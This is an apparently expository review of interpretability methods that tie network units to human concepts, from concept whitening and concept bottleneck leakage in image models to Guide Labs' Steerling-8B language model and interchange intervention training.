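*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) keeps the layer at its full size, so the network can still use unlabelled information. The concept examples can come from a different dataset from the main task's images. The paper's module replaces batch normalisation, a common step that gives each unit a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The module first whitens the layer's activations z:

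ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Here μ is the vector of the units' means, and Σ is their covariance matrix, with each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere. After whitening, every unit has a variance of 1 and no two units are correlated. Rotating the result preserves both properties, so whitening alone does not determine the axes.

The second step uses this freedom. It looks for a matrix Q whose columns q₁, q₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For the k labelled concepts, it maximises

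Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the examples of concept j).

The module's output is Qᵀψ(z), and its j-th unit should be most active on examples of concept j.

Suppose two units respond to lamps and nightstands as h1 = 1 + 3a − b and h2 = 2.6a + 1.8b, where a is 1 if a lamp is present and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for nightstands. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, the units have means of 2 and 2.2, variances of 2.5, and a covariance of 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. One valid whitening matrix W has 0.75 on its diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere.

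| Image contains | h1, h2 | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 0 | −1, −2.2 | −0.2, −1.4 | −1, −1 |
| Lamp only | 4, 2.6 | 2, 0.4 | 1.4, −0.2 | 1, −1 |
| Nightstand only | 0, 1.8 | −2, −0.4 | −1.4, 0.2 | −1, 1 |
| Both | 3, 4.4 | 1, 2.2 | 0.2, 1.4 | 1, 1 |

After whitening, the units are uncorrelated, but each still mixes the two concepts. The average whitened activation is (0.8, 0.6) for images with a lamp and (−0.6, 0.8) for images with a nightstand. These two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so they are the best columns for Q. After the rotation, the first unit is 1 whenever there is a lamp and −1 otherwise, whether or not there is a nightstand.

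In a real network, the earlier layers keep changing, so training alternates between two goals. On batches from the main task, Q stays fixed and the rest of the network learns to classify. After every 20 batches, the concept examples go through the network and only Q changes. An ordinary gradient step would spoil the right angles between its columns, so Chen and colleagues use the update

Q_new = (I + ηA/2)⁻¹ (I − ηA/2) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ,

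where I is the identity matrix, G is the gradient and η is the step size. Transposing A only reverses its sign, which makes the matrix in front of Q a rotation, so the columns stay at right angles.

They added the module to four image classifiers already trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, then trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. Each run in this test aligned only three concepts, which is a mild constraint.

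Purity measures how well the activation on one axis distinguishes images of its concept from images of 79 others. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept gets a higher activation than a random image of another concept, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The whitened axes generally scored higher than the best single filter of an ordinary network and than directions found after training. A high score shows that the axis responds selectively to its concept among those tested, but other axes may also carry information about it.

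Chen and colleagues also compared whole patterns of activation, dividing the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network, 0.35 in a network with whitening, and 0.85 in a network that had no whitening but had a loss for classifying concepts from designated units.

The labels can still mislead about what a unit detects. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of a network, the "airplane" axis responded most to white or grey objects on a blue background. A layer that early cannot recognise an aeroplane, so the rotation aligned the axis with the closest available feature.

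### How accurate concept units leak

The network with a ratio of 0.85 had learned to classify the concepts without separating them much. A concept loss leaves a unit free to carry other information, and it also doesn't limit how the unit reaches its answer. This is easy to miss in the bird experiments, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote, to remove noise. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then output the 112 attributes it had learned for that species. Its black-wing unit would be accurate even if it used no information from the wing.

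Most concept units are also soft: they pass on a score such as 0.97 instead of a yes or no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how these scores can carry information beyond whether each concept is present. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. It could give cats 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for tail, and dogs the reverse. Both concepts would be correct for every animal, but the label predictor f could still identify the animal by checking which score is higher.

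The concept loss barely penalises this code. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.99 and 0.97 give a total loss only 0.000104 higher than two scores of 0.98. The code can lower the loss on the answer by up to 0.693, so joint training would favour it unless λ were above about 6,700. The code also makes it dangerous to correct scores by hand. If a person confirms that a dog has fur and sets the fur score to 1, that score now exceeds the tail score and the model answers "cat".

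Leakage doesn't require joint training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained two units to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using a dataset with all fours and fives removed. They then froze those units and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Its accuracy was 69%, although it should have been 50% because the true concept values were always "no".

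The concept units' scores can carry information about whether a digit is odd or even, even though the units were never trained on that distinction. A score for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and some digits lie closer to that boundary than others. In this dataset, the score had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most, and those positions alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

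Meaningless concepts can also support accurate predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of images at random and treated each cut as a concept. With 100 such concepts, soft scores predicted whether a digit was even with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for yes-or-no values and 99% for the original pixels. Good performance through a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that its concepts matter to the task. In another of their tests, replacing the concept units' linear outputs with outputs squeezed between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%.

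A missing concept makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are present. If only two of the concepts are known, the answer is certain when they agree and has even odds when they differ, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%. A jointly trained model with units for only those two concepts was more than 90% accurate. Each unit predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97, but also predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75.

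Adding a spare third unit did not reliably isolate the unlabelled concept. Across training runs, the spare unit's AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4, and the unit sometimes encoded the other concepts as well. Even with all three concepts labelled, each unit predicted the other two units' concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

Whitening doesn't prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a small whitened network on handwritten digits and aligned two axes with the concepts "is a one" and "is a two". They then trained a separate network to identify digits from the output of a single axis. This second network recognised ones, twos and threes with more than 95% accuracy from any axis, aligned or not. They ran this test on one selected trial in which both aligned axes had AUCs above 0.9, because in most trials only one concept aligned well.

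The main reason is that each unit in these networks is a filter, which produces a grid of activations covering the image. The rotation and the purity score use a single number to summarise the grid, but later layers receive the whole grid. The grid is a coarse picture of the digit, so it is not very surprising that another network can read it. The result is a stronger objection to using whitening on image filters than to the rotation itself, because a layer with one number per unit would have no such grid to read.

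Information about the lamp could still reach other units by a second route, because uncorrelated units can share information. For example, an unlabelled unit might be 0 when there is no lamp and either 1 or −1, equally often, when there is one. Its correlation with the lamp unit is zero, yet its absolute value shows exactly whether a lamp is present. In a layer with 512 units and seven concepts, this could happen on any of the 505 unlabelled axes, since whitening requires only that they have unit variance and be uncorrelated. Whitening therefore makes the lamp easy to find but does not guarantee that the lamp axis holds all the information about it, so deleting that axis may leave a usable copy elsewhere.

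### Hard concepts and side channels

The simplest remedy is to make the units hard, so that f receives only 0 or 1. Havasi and colleagues train f on the true concept values. For a new image, they sample many sets of yes-or-no concepts from g's probabilities and average f's predictions over them. Scores of 0.97 and 0.99 then both become 1 almost every time, so they no longer work as a code for cats and dogs.

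This reveals two weaknesses that leakage hid. One is that an ordinary concept predictor treats the concepts as independent once it has seen the image, so it may sample "fur" and "scales" together. Havasi and colleagues replaced it with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions for each new one. Their bird results follow. Concept accuracy counts an image as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

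| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted all the concepts in an image correctly, yet it classified the species about as well as any other model. This is compatible with the low concept errors that Koh and colleagues reported, because they averaged the errors over individual concepts. If each of 112 concepts had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right in only about 3% of images.

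Stopping leakage does not explain all of the advantage of hard concepts in this table. The soft independent model and the plain hard model both fit their concept units to the labels alone, yet their concept accuracy differs by 20 points. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, which may explain much of the gap. They also gave the hard models a more powerful f. Since all birds of a species share the same labels, getting every concept right is nearly the same as identifying the species, which favours a predictor that learns which combinations of concepts occur. On hospital records, where concepts such as "severe fever" varied from one measurement to the next, the autoregressive model got all 22 concepts right 41.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the best soft models.

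The evidence from corrections is more convincing. As Havasi and colleagues replaced more of the predicted concept values with true ones, the hard models improved on both datasets, while the soft sequential and joint models quickly got worse. The soft models still made mistakes when every concept was corrected, because the corrections had removed information that f relied on, which was encoded in the soft values.

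The other weakness is an incomplete list of concepts. A hard model can't use information that the list omits, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, 100 of them for the birds. Koh and colleagues had warned that this second path to the output could make corrections ineffective. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, corrections worked about as well as in a model trained on the full list, except when the list was very short. Users can also average out the side channel to get a prediction based only on the named concepts. Training took about five times as long for the autoregressive bird model as for the soft ones, and about 19 times as long for the hospital model with a side channel.

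Hard values also discard the concept predictor's uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to recover it by running the predictor several times with random units switched off. Averaging the soft scores from these runs still leaked information. When predictions made from yes-or-no values were averaged instead, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should, on test data whose concepts were useless by design. On the odd-or-even task, however, the extra runs did not improve on plain hard concepts.

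Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that hard units solve the problem, since 100 random yes-or-no concepts predicted even digits with 78.3% accuracy. This result does not show that the units carried anything beyond their concepts, because a hundred yes-or-no answers describe an image in some detail, whatever the questions are. It is a reason to keep the list of concepts short and meaningful. Hard units could still leak information through a pattern of mistakes that looks deliberate, but training g on the concept labels alone does not reward such a pattern.

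### Choosing the concepts

Leakage is often a sign that the list of concepts is poor. Mahinpei and colleagues describe a shop where only acidic grapefruit and small apples sell. About half of the grapefruit and half of the apples sell, so the concepts "grapefruit" and "apple" are useless for predicting sales, although soft scores for them might leak weight and acidity. Replacing them with "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple" makes it possible to predict sales perfectly. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing soft and hard versions of a model, and asking experts to revise the concepts if the soft version does much better.

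Havasi and colleagues measure how much a list leaves out with the ratio

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

where I is mutual information. It compares what the concepts reveal about the answer with what the concepts and the input reveal together. They call it a completeness score, although it concerns the list of concepts and does not test where the network stores them. In the task with three concepts, the full input determines the answer, which is worth one bit. Two of the concepts provide half a bit on average, so C is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the input adds nothing to the concepts.

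Correlated concepts are a particular problem for whitening. Suppose lamps and nightstands appear together in 40% of images, neither appears in another 40%, and each appears alone in 10%. Suppose also that the layer already separates them perfectly, with one unit for lamps and another for nightstands, each equal to 1 when its object is present and −1 when it is absent. These units are correlated because the objects are, and whitening has to remove the correlation. Even with the best rotation, this mixes the two units, so the lamp unit has an activation of 1.58 for a lamp alone but 0.79 for a lamp beside a nightstand.

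Chen and colleagues recognise the difficulty, giving aeroplanes and sky as an example. They suggest grouping related concepts and allowing units to be correlated within a group but not between groups. The constraint would then separate bedroom furniture from aircraft, but would no longer separate a lamp from a nightstand.

An earlier approach, cited by Chen and colleagues, doesn't require a list of concepts. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* by Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018) adds a loss to each filter in a late layer of an image classifier. The loss encourages each filter to respond at one place on objects of a single class and stay inactive on other classes. A filter may learn to detect an animal's head even though nobody has labelled heads. People still have to work out afterwards which part each filter detects, and because the loss treats filters separately, two of them can learn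 to detect the same part.

### Measuring leakage since 2025

Recent work has concentrated on measuring leakage, which ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

meaning that the unit for concept i tells more about the answer Y than the true concept does. In the case of cats and dogs, the true value of "fur" gives no information about the animal, while the fur score gives one bit. This standard is fairer to correlated concepts than whitening is, because it allows a unit whatever information the concept itself provides.

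These quantities are hard to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their estimates depended on the classifier used to make them. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. They validated their measure mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer and checks whether the learned versions predict the answer better than the true ones. In one example, a model for recognising men encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

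A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, each trained once. Its measure of task leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept with a vector, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for an energy-based version, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept units need no hidden information, and changing them would not give a person control over the answer. A leakage score needs to be paired with a test of whether the output depends on the concept units.

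Researchers have several remedies for leakage but no agreed measure for comparing them. The penalty from Almudévar and colleagues, which makes each unit predictable from its concept label, addresses leakage most directly. They regard hard concepts as an ad hoc way of limiting information, and warn that using a vector for each concept tends to increase leakage. Others now question whether all leakage is bad, and the title of *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) refers to a benign kind. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some models lose a lot of accuracy when they must predict from the concept units alone. That is a good reason to tolerate leakage in a model that only needs to be accurate, but not when the aim is to remove a function by deleting its unit, since the deletion would also remove whatever had leaked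 into that unit.

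## Do concept units work in a large language model?

The concept bottleneck for bird photographs used 112 labelled concepts. A language model writes about tax law, ice cream and computer code, so it needs many thousands of concepts. Its training text also has no concept labels. Guide Labs, an AI company, tried to solve both problems with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters whose weights it released in February 2026. Guide Labs itself ran all the Steerling experiments described below, and it often used another language model to score the results.

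### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling, explains how other language models did the labelling. The company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long, and had a language model tag each chunk with short phrases. This produced 14 million different tags, which an algorithm grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, including "mindfulness and relaxation" and "blockchain-based digital assets". A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

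The names are better than the labels. Guide Labs showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked whether they formed a recognisable idea, and 55% of the answers were clearly positive. In a second test, on 34 concepts, raters scored how well different names fitted the words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts. However, when a language model judged whether the labels suited new chunks of text, the average was only 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

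### One token through the concept module

Steerling's main body is a transformer, the stack of layers used in most language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), its 32 layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 activations. An ordinary model multiplies h by a list of weights W_y for each possible token y. The result is that token's logit, a score that the model then converts into a probability. Guide Labs inserts a concept module just before this step, which rewrites the hidden state as

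h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts, which are those in the library. Each has a unit whose activation kᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and a learned direction Kᵢ with 4,096 components. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results, so k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and acquire their meanings during training. The residual is ε = h − k̂ − û.

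The company's example is the sentence "Alice likes ice cream", with "likes" hidden. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The labels for this chunk are "female" and "dessert". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the hidden state has only two activations, h = (2, 1), and the weights for "likes" are (1, 2). The other numbers in this table are also invented.

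| Part | Activation × direction | Result | Contribution to "likes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 0.9 × (1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.45) | 1.8 |
| Female | 0.8 × (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 |
| Residual | what remains of h | (0.3, 0.25) | 0.8 |
| Total | | (2, 1) | 4.0 |

Each contribution is exact because the model computes the logit from the concept units using only multiplication and addition. Setting the dessert unit to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logit for "likes" from 4.0 to 2.2. The final version of Steerling uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones for each token, so a person has at most 160 contributions and the residual to examine.

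This design gives every concept its own unit. Guide Labs says it avoids superposition because every concept also has its own direction, but the directions still have to overlap, since 33,732 of them share a space of 4,096 dimensions. The directions of the discovered concepts are even more crowded, because the company restricted them to a space of 256 dimensions to save memory. Strengthening one concept can therefore also raise the scores of words that belong to others.

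### Keeping the parts apart

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, calculated from h̄. The second compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so Guide Labs combines a concept's activations over the chunk's tokens into

P = 1 − Π(1 − k_t),

the probability that the concept appears at least once, where k_t is the activation at token t and Π means multiplying over all the tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give P = 0.93. But an activation of just 0.01 on each of 150 tokens gives 0.78, so the loss does not require the unit to locate the concept. It also treats an unlabelled concept as absent, even though the labelling process establishes only which concepts are present.

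The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply the part of h that the correct known concepts leave out. The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û to keep the discovered concepts from repeating the known ones. Uncorrelated parts can still share information, as they did in the whitened layers of image models. Guide Labs argues that a linear measure is appropriate because the logits are linear in both parts. That is a good argument about contributions to the logits, but it doesn't establish that û contains no information about a concept. None of the four losses directly separates one known concept from another.

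The language-modelling loss can also push extra information into the concept units, as it did in the image bottlenecks. To limit this, Guide Labs sometimes builds k̂ from the labels instead of the units' own activations. It lowered the probability of doing this from 1 to 0.5 during pretraining, the main stage of training, and to 0 during a shorter second stage. When the company let the probability fall to 0 during pretraining in a smaller model, benchmark results hardly changed. But the score for how well the concepts' names matched the words they promoted stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5. The model could evidently predict text well without its concept directions meaning what their names suggested.

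### Scaling and performance

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, tested an earlier version of the module. They trained models of three sizes on the same data and found that average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with or without it. They called interpretability a "fixed tax" that does not grow with the size of the model.

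The technical report has a larger set of experiments, on models whose main bodies range from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. Guide Labs again concludes that the module carries a small, fixed performance penalty, but the fitted curves are weaker evidence for this than they look. In those curves, the loss falls faster with the module than without it. Guide Labs attributes this to a handicap at small sizes, since the module makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling's. The main experiments with the module also cover only a 31-fold range of computing power, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest of those experiments.

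The company fitted similar curves to four measures of interpretability and used them to predict Steerling's results:

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Share of the logits from the concept module | Higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts' names and the words they promote (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

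All four improved as computing power increased. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of a larger model and more training text. A larger model mainly improved the detection of concepts and the separation of known concepts from discovered ones, while more text mainly improved the match with the names.

Steerling's separation worsened late in pretraining. According to Guide Labs, the dependence measure stayed near zero for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose to about 2.7. The company attributes the rise to two changes in the training schedule, which made Steerling fill in more hidden tokens at once and rely more on predicted concepts than on the labels. The second stage brought the measure down to 1.55, still well above its early values.

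On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averages 51.6%. Guide Labs compares this with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 49.3% for DeepSeek 7B and between 60.0% and 67.3% for four other open models, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The lead over Llama 2 comes from school mathematics problems, on which Steerling scores 44.4% and Llama 2 scores 13.1%. Steerling had scored only 14.0% on them before the second stage, which included extra mathematics. Without that benchmark, Llama 2 is slightly ahead, with 54.0% against 52.9%. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module on the scores.

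### How much work does the residual do?

The share of 0.876 in the table means that about 12% of the logits comes from the residual. The calculation adds the absolute contributions of k̂, û and ε, then divides the sum of the first two by the total. In the example with "likes", the share is (2.2 + 1.0)/4.0, or 80%. Because this figure combines known and discovered concepts, a high value does not mean that most of the prediction comes from named concepts. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to fill in for the known ones, so the discovered concepts could act as a second residual.

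Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained Steerling model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence that the model does not depend heavily on the residual for those tasks. Randomly dropping some of the residual during training had prepared the model for this test.

Removing the residual before training had a much larger effect. In a Guide Labs experiment with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the best ending for a short passage, levelled off at around 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it. The language-modelling loss was also clearly worse without it. The company therefore kept the residual, although the earlier design by Ismail and colleagues had none and sent every prediction through the concepts.

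### What being on the path to the output guarantees

A unit trained to match a label may look interpretable while the layers before it stay entangled and the output depends mainly on other parts of the network. Guide Labs replies that its model uses the concepts to compute its output. Removing a concept's contribution changes the logits by a known amount, whereas a probe has no effect on the output.

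This is a real advantage over a probe, but an exact split doesn't show that a direction is meaningful. For any vector r, even a random one, the hidden state is h = r + (h − r), so the logit splits exactly into a contribution from r and a contribution from the rest. The directions get their meaning only from the training.

The residual also makes h̄ equal to h unless someone edits the module, so in ordinary use Steerling produces the same output as if h went straight to the final step. An edit works only because the residual keeps its pre-edit value. Anyone with the weights could restore a deleted concept by bypassing the module.

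Even without a bypass, deleting a concept would not remove the knowledge behind it. The module comes after all 32 layers, so by the time the dessert unit becomes active, the model has already done the processing needed to recognise that the sentence is about dessert. Switching off the unit changes which words are likely to come out, but not the weights that did this processing. Guide Labs does not claim otherwise. It limits its definition of interpretability to specified questions about an output and says that this does not make the whole model understandable.

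Guide Labs's experiments on steering show that the earlier layers can be only loosely tied to the concept units. Steering means strengthening or weakening a concept while the model writes. The company took a version of Steerling from late in pretraining and added a concept's direction to the hidden states in earlier layers. A language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

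| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, direction added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the second stage, direction added | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Adding a concept's direction made the text express the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but made the text worse. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never activated their own units, however strongly Guide Labs added their directions. The company's explanation is that the model was not trained with such additions. The failure also means that, for these concepts, the unit does not reliably detect the direction that promotes the right words. The second stage trained Steerling to respond to added directions, which improved the scores, but the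 combined score was still no higher than prompting had achieved before that training.

Weakening a concept has its own side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted the contribution of a concept about publishing, words the concept had been suppressing became more likely, including "problem" and "breakpoints". The company now subtracts the contribution only from words the concept promotes, and pushes the hidden states away from the concept in earlier layers. This may be a good way to keep a topic out of the text, but its success would not show that the concept was confined to one unit.

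Leakage is harder to judge. Guide Labs acknowledges that a unit called "sports" could also carry information about gender, but none of the four measures tests for this. To find copies of a concept elsewhere, a researcher could try to decode it from û and ε.

### Adversarial training and mixed-in concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (CB-LLM) by Sun and co-workers (2025) deals with such copies more directly. Its text generator also has unlabelled units beside the concept units. A classifier is trained to recover the concepts from the unlabelled units, while the model is trained to make the classifier fail. This adversarial training can remove copies that a covariance penalty would miss, if the classifier is flexible enough to find them. It does not stop other information from entering the concept units, which can still detect only concepts that the earlier layers hold. Guide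 Labs also points out that the concept sets in CB-LLM cover narrow tasks, such as classifying reviews by sentiment or news stories by topic.

CoCoMix, another method from 2025, uses concepts earlier in the computation. The model learns to predict concepts partway through its layers, then mixes a vector built from these predictions into the hidden state. Later layers can use that vector, so changing a concept could affect how the model processes the text as well as which words it outputs. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on another model, so people have to interpret them afterwards. The ordinary hidden state also continues through the network, so later layers can get the same information without using the predicted concepts.

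## How can a unit be trained to play a set part in a computation?

A concept label can tie a unit to a property of the input, such as "contains a lamp", without determining how the network uses that unit. If a unit's assigned role is a step in a calculation, such as holding a subtotal, it fulfils that role only if later layers use its value in the right way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which trains for that use directly. A researcher writes a small program that solves the task and assigns its variables to particular units. The network is then trained so that swapping those units' activations between two inputs changes its output in the same way that swapping the variable's value changes the program's output.

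### Swapping a subtotal

A program can add three numbers by computing the subtotal S = a + b, then outputting S + c. Suppose a researcher assigns S to a group of units, G, in a neural network. The right answer for the input (1, 2, 3) is 6, and the subtotal for (4, 5, 6) is 9. Copying G's activations from the second run into the first should change the first answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network still outputs 6, it doesn't use G for the subtotal.

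One swap cannot settle what G holds. If G held b + c instead, the same swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the second input, the two possibilities come apart: a unit group holding a + b gives 12, and one holding b + c gives 13. Training therefore uses many pairs of inputs x and x′, and minimises

Σ ℓ( P(x; S ← x′), N(x; G ← x′) ).

Here P(x; S ← x′) is the program's output on x when S has its value from x′, N(x; G ← x′) is the network's output on x when G has its activations from x′, and ℓ measures the difference between the two outputs. With squared error, if the network outputs 6 when the program outputs 12, the loss is 36. Researchers usually add the ordinary loss on unswapped inputs.

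The gradient of this loss reaches the weights through both runs. The gradient through the run on x′ changes how G computes the subtotal, and the gradient through the run on x changes what the other units contribute. The loss doesn't require G's activations to equal 9, so G can encode the subtotal in any form that later layers can use.

If the loss is zero for every pair, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that corresponding swaps in the network and the program always have matching results. Otherwise, Geiger and colleagues report the share of swaps on which the two agree, called swap accuracy below.

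Their smallest example shows that a network can give correct answers even when its units don't play their assigned parts exactly. The network must answer "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its first unit, meant to hold p, computes 0.45p + 0.05q. Its second, meant to hold q, computes 0.05p + 0.5q. The network answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1, which gives the right answer on all four inputs but on only 26 of the 32 possible swaps. When both inputs are 1, the intended parts add up to only 0.95, so the network needs both leaked amounts of 0.05 to exceed the threshold. One training step raises the main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold, and swap accuracy rises to 100%. But the two leaking weights stay at 0.05, so swap accuracy can be perfect while each unit still carries a trace of the other's input, as long as the trace doesn't change an answer.

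### Results on images and language

Geiger and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives that use the same program. Multi-task training adds a classifier that predicts each variable from its assigned units, much like the concept loss in a bottleneck model. Data augmentation swaps parts of the inputs instead of the activations.

The first task used by Geiger and colleagues shows four handwritten digits in a grid. The top left digit determines which of the others is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top right digit, if it is 4 to 6, the bottom left, and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom right. The training images left out certain digits in each of the three answer positions, and the test images had those digits in those positions. They assigned each digit to the matching quarter of an early layer.

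| Training | Test accuracy | Test swap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention, same-position swaps only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows that most of the gain in accuracy comes from new combinations of data, which is why simple augmentation produces nearly as large a gain. In the successful runs, the researchers also copied activations from one quarter into another, so the network practised with digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images. Without those swaps, it did no better than with ordinary training.

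The second task was to follow commands such as walking to a small yellow square in a grid world. The program's variables were the target's size, colour and shape and its horizontal and vertical distance. On combinations of size and shape missing from the training data, interchange intervention training reached 65.7%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training and 39.5% for multi-task training. On new combinations of colour and shape, multi-task training was slightly ahead, at 76.9% against 74.1%. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every test, but it reached only 14.7% when the target lay in a new direction and 25.8% when the route was longer than any in training.

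The third task gives the clearest evidence that the method changes a network's internal organisation. BERT, an older language model, had to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The program had a single intermediate variable, the logical relation between two phrases. Data augmentation made the answers perfect but left swap accuracy very low. With interchange intervention training, answer accuracy and swap accuracy were both close to 100%, as long as the researchers assigned the variable to the sixth layer or later.

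A researcher cannot assign a function to just any units. For the digits, Geiger and colleagues had to place each variable directly above its own part of the image, and placing the variables in layers near the output did not work. In the grid world, the choice of units also substantially affected performance.

### Units outside the program

The loss covers only swaps of assigned units, so the others can still take part in the computation. Suppose a network computes a + b + c by adding four units, h1 = a + b, h2 = c, h3 = a and h4 = −a, and the researcher has assigned only the first two. Since h3 and h4 cancel whenever they come from the same input, every swap of h1 or h2 gives the right answer. But copying h3 alone from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) changes the output from 6 to 9. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *InterpBench* with a network that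 should compute 3x + 2.

Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training, adds the penalty

Σ ℓ( y(x), N(x; U ← x′) ),

where U is an unassigned unit or component and y(x) is the right answer for x. Swapping U should change nothing. In the example, the swap of h3 costs (6 − 9)² = 9, and training can remove the cost by setting the weights that read h3 and h4 to zero.

That would stop the two units from influencing the output, but both would still contain *a*, and later layers could learn to use it again if retrained. The method therefore protects against recovery less than its name suggests.

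### Networks with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues developed the strict method to test other interpretability methods. Many of these search a trained network for a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task. Their results are hard to check because nobody knows the true circuits of ordinarily trained transformers. The tool Tracr can turn a program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, so the result is a poor substitute for a trained model.

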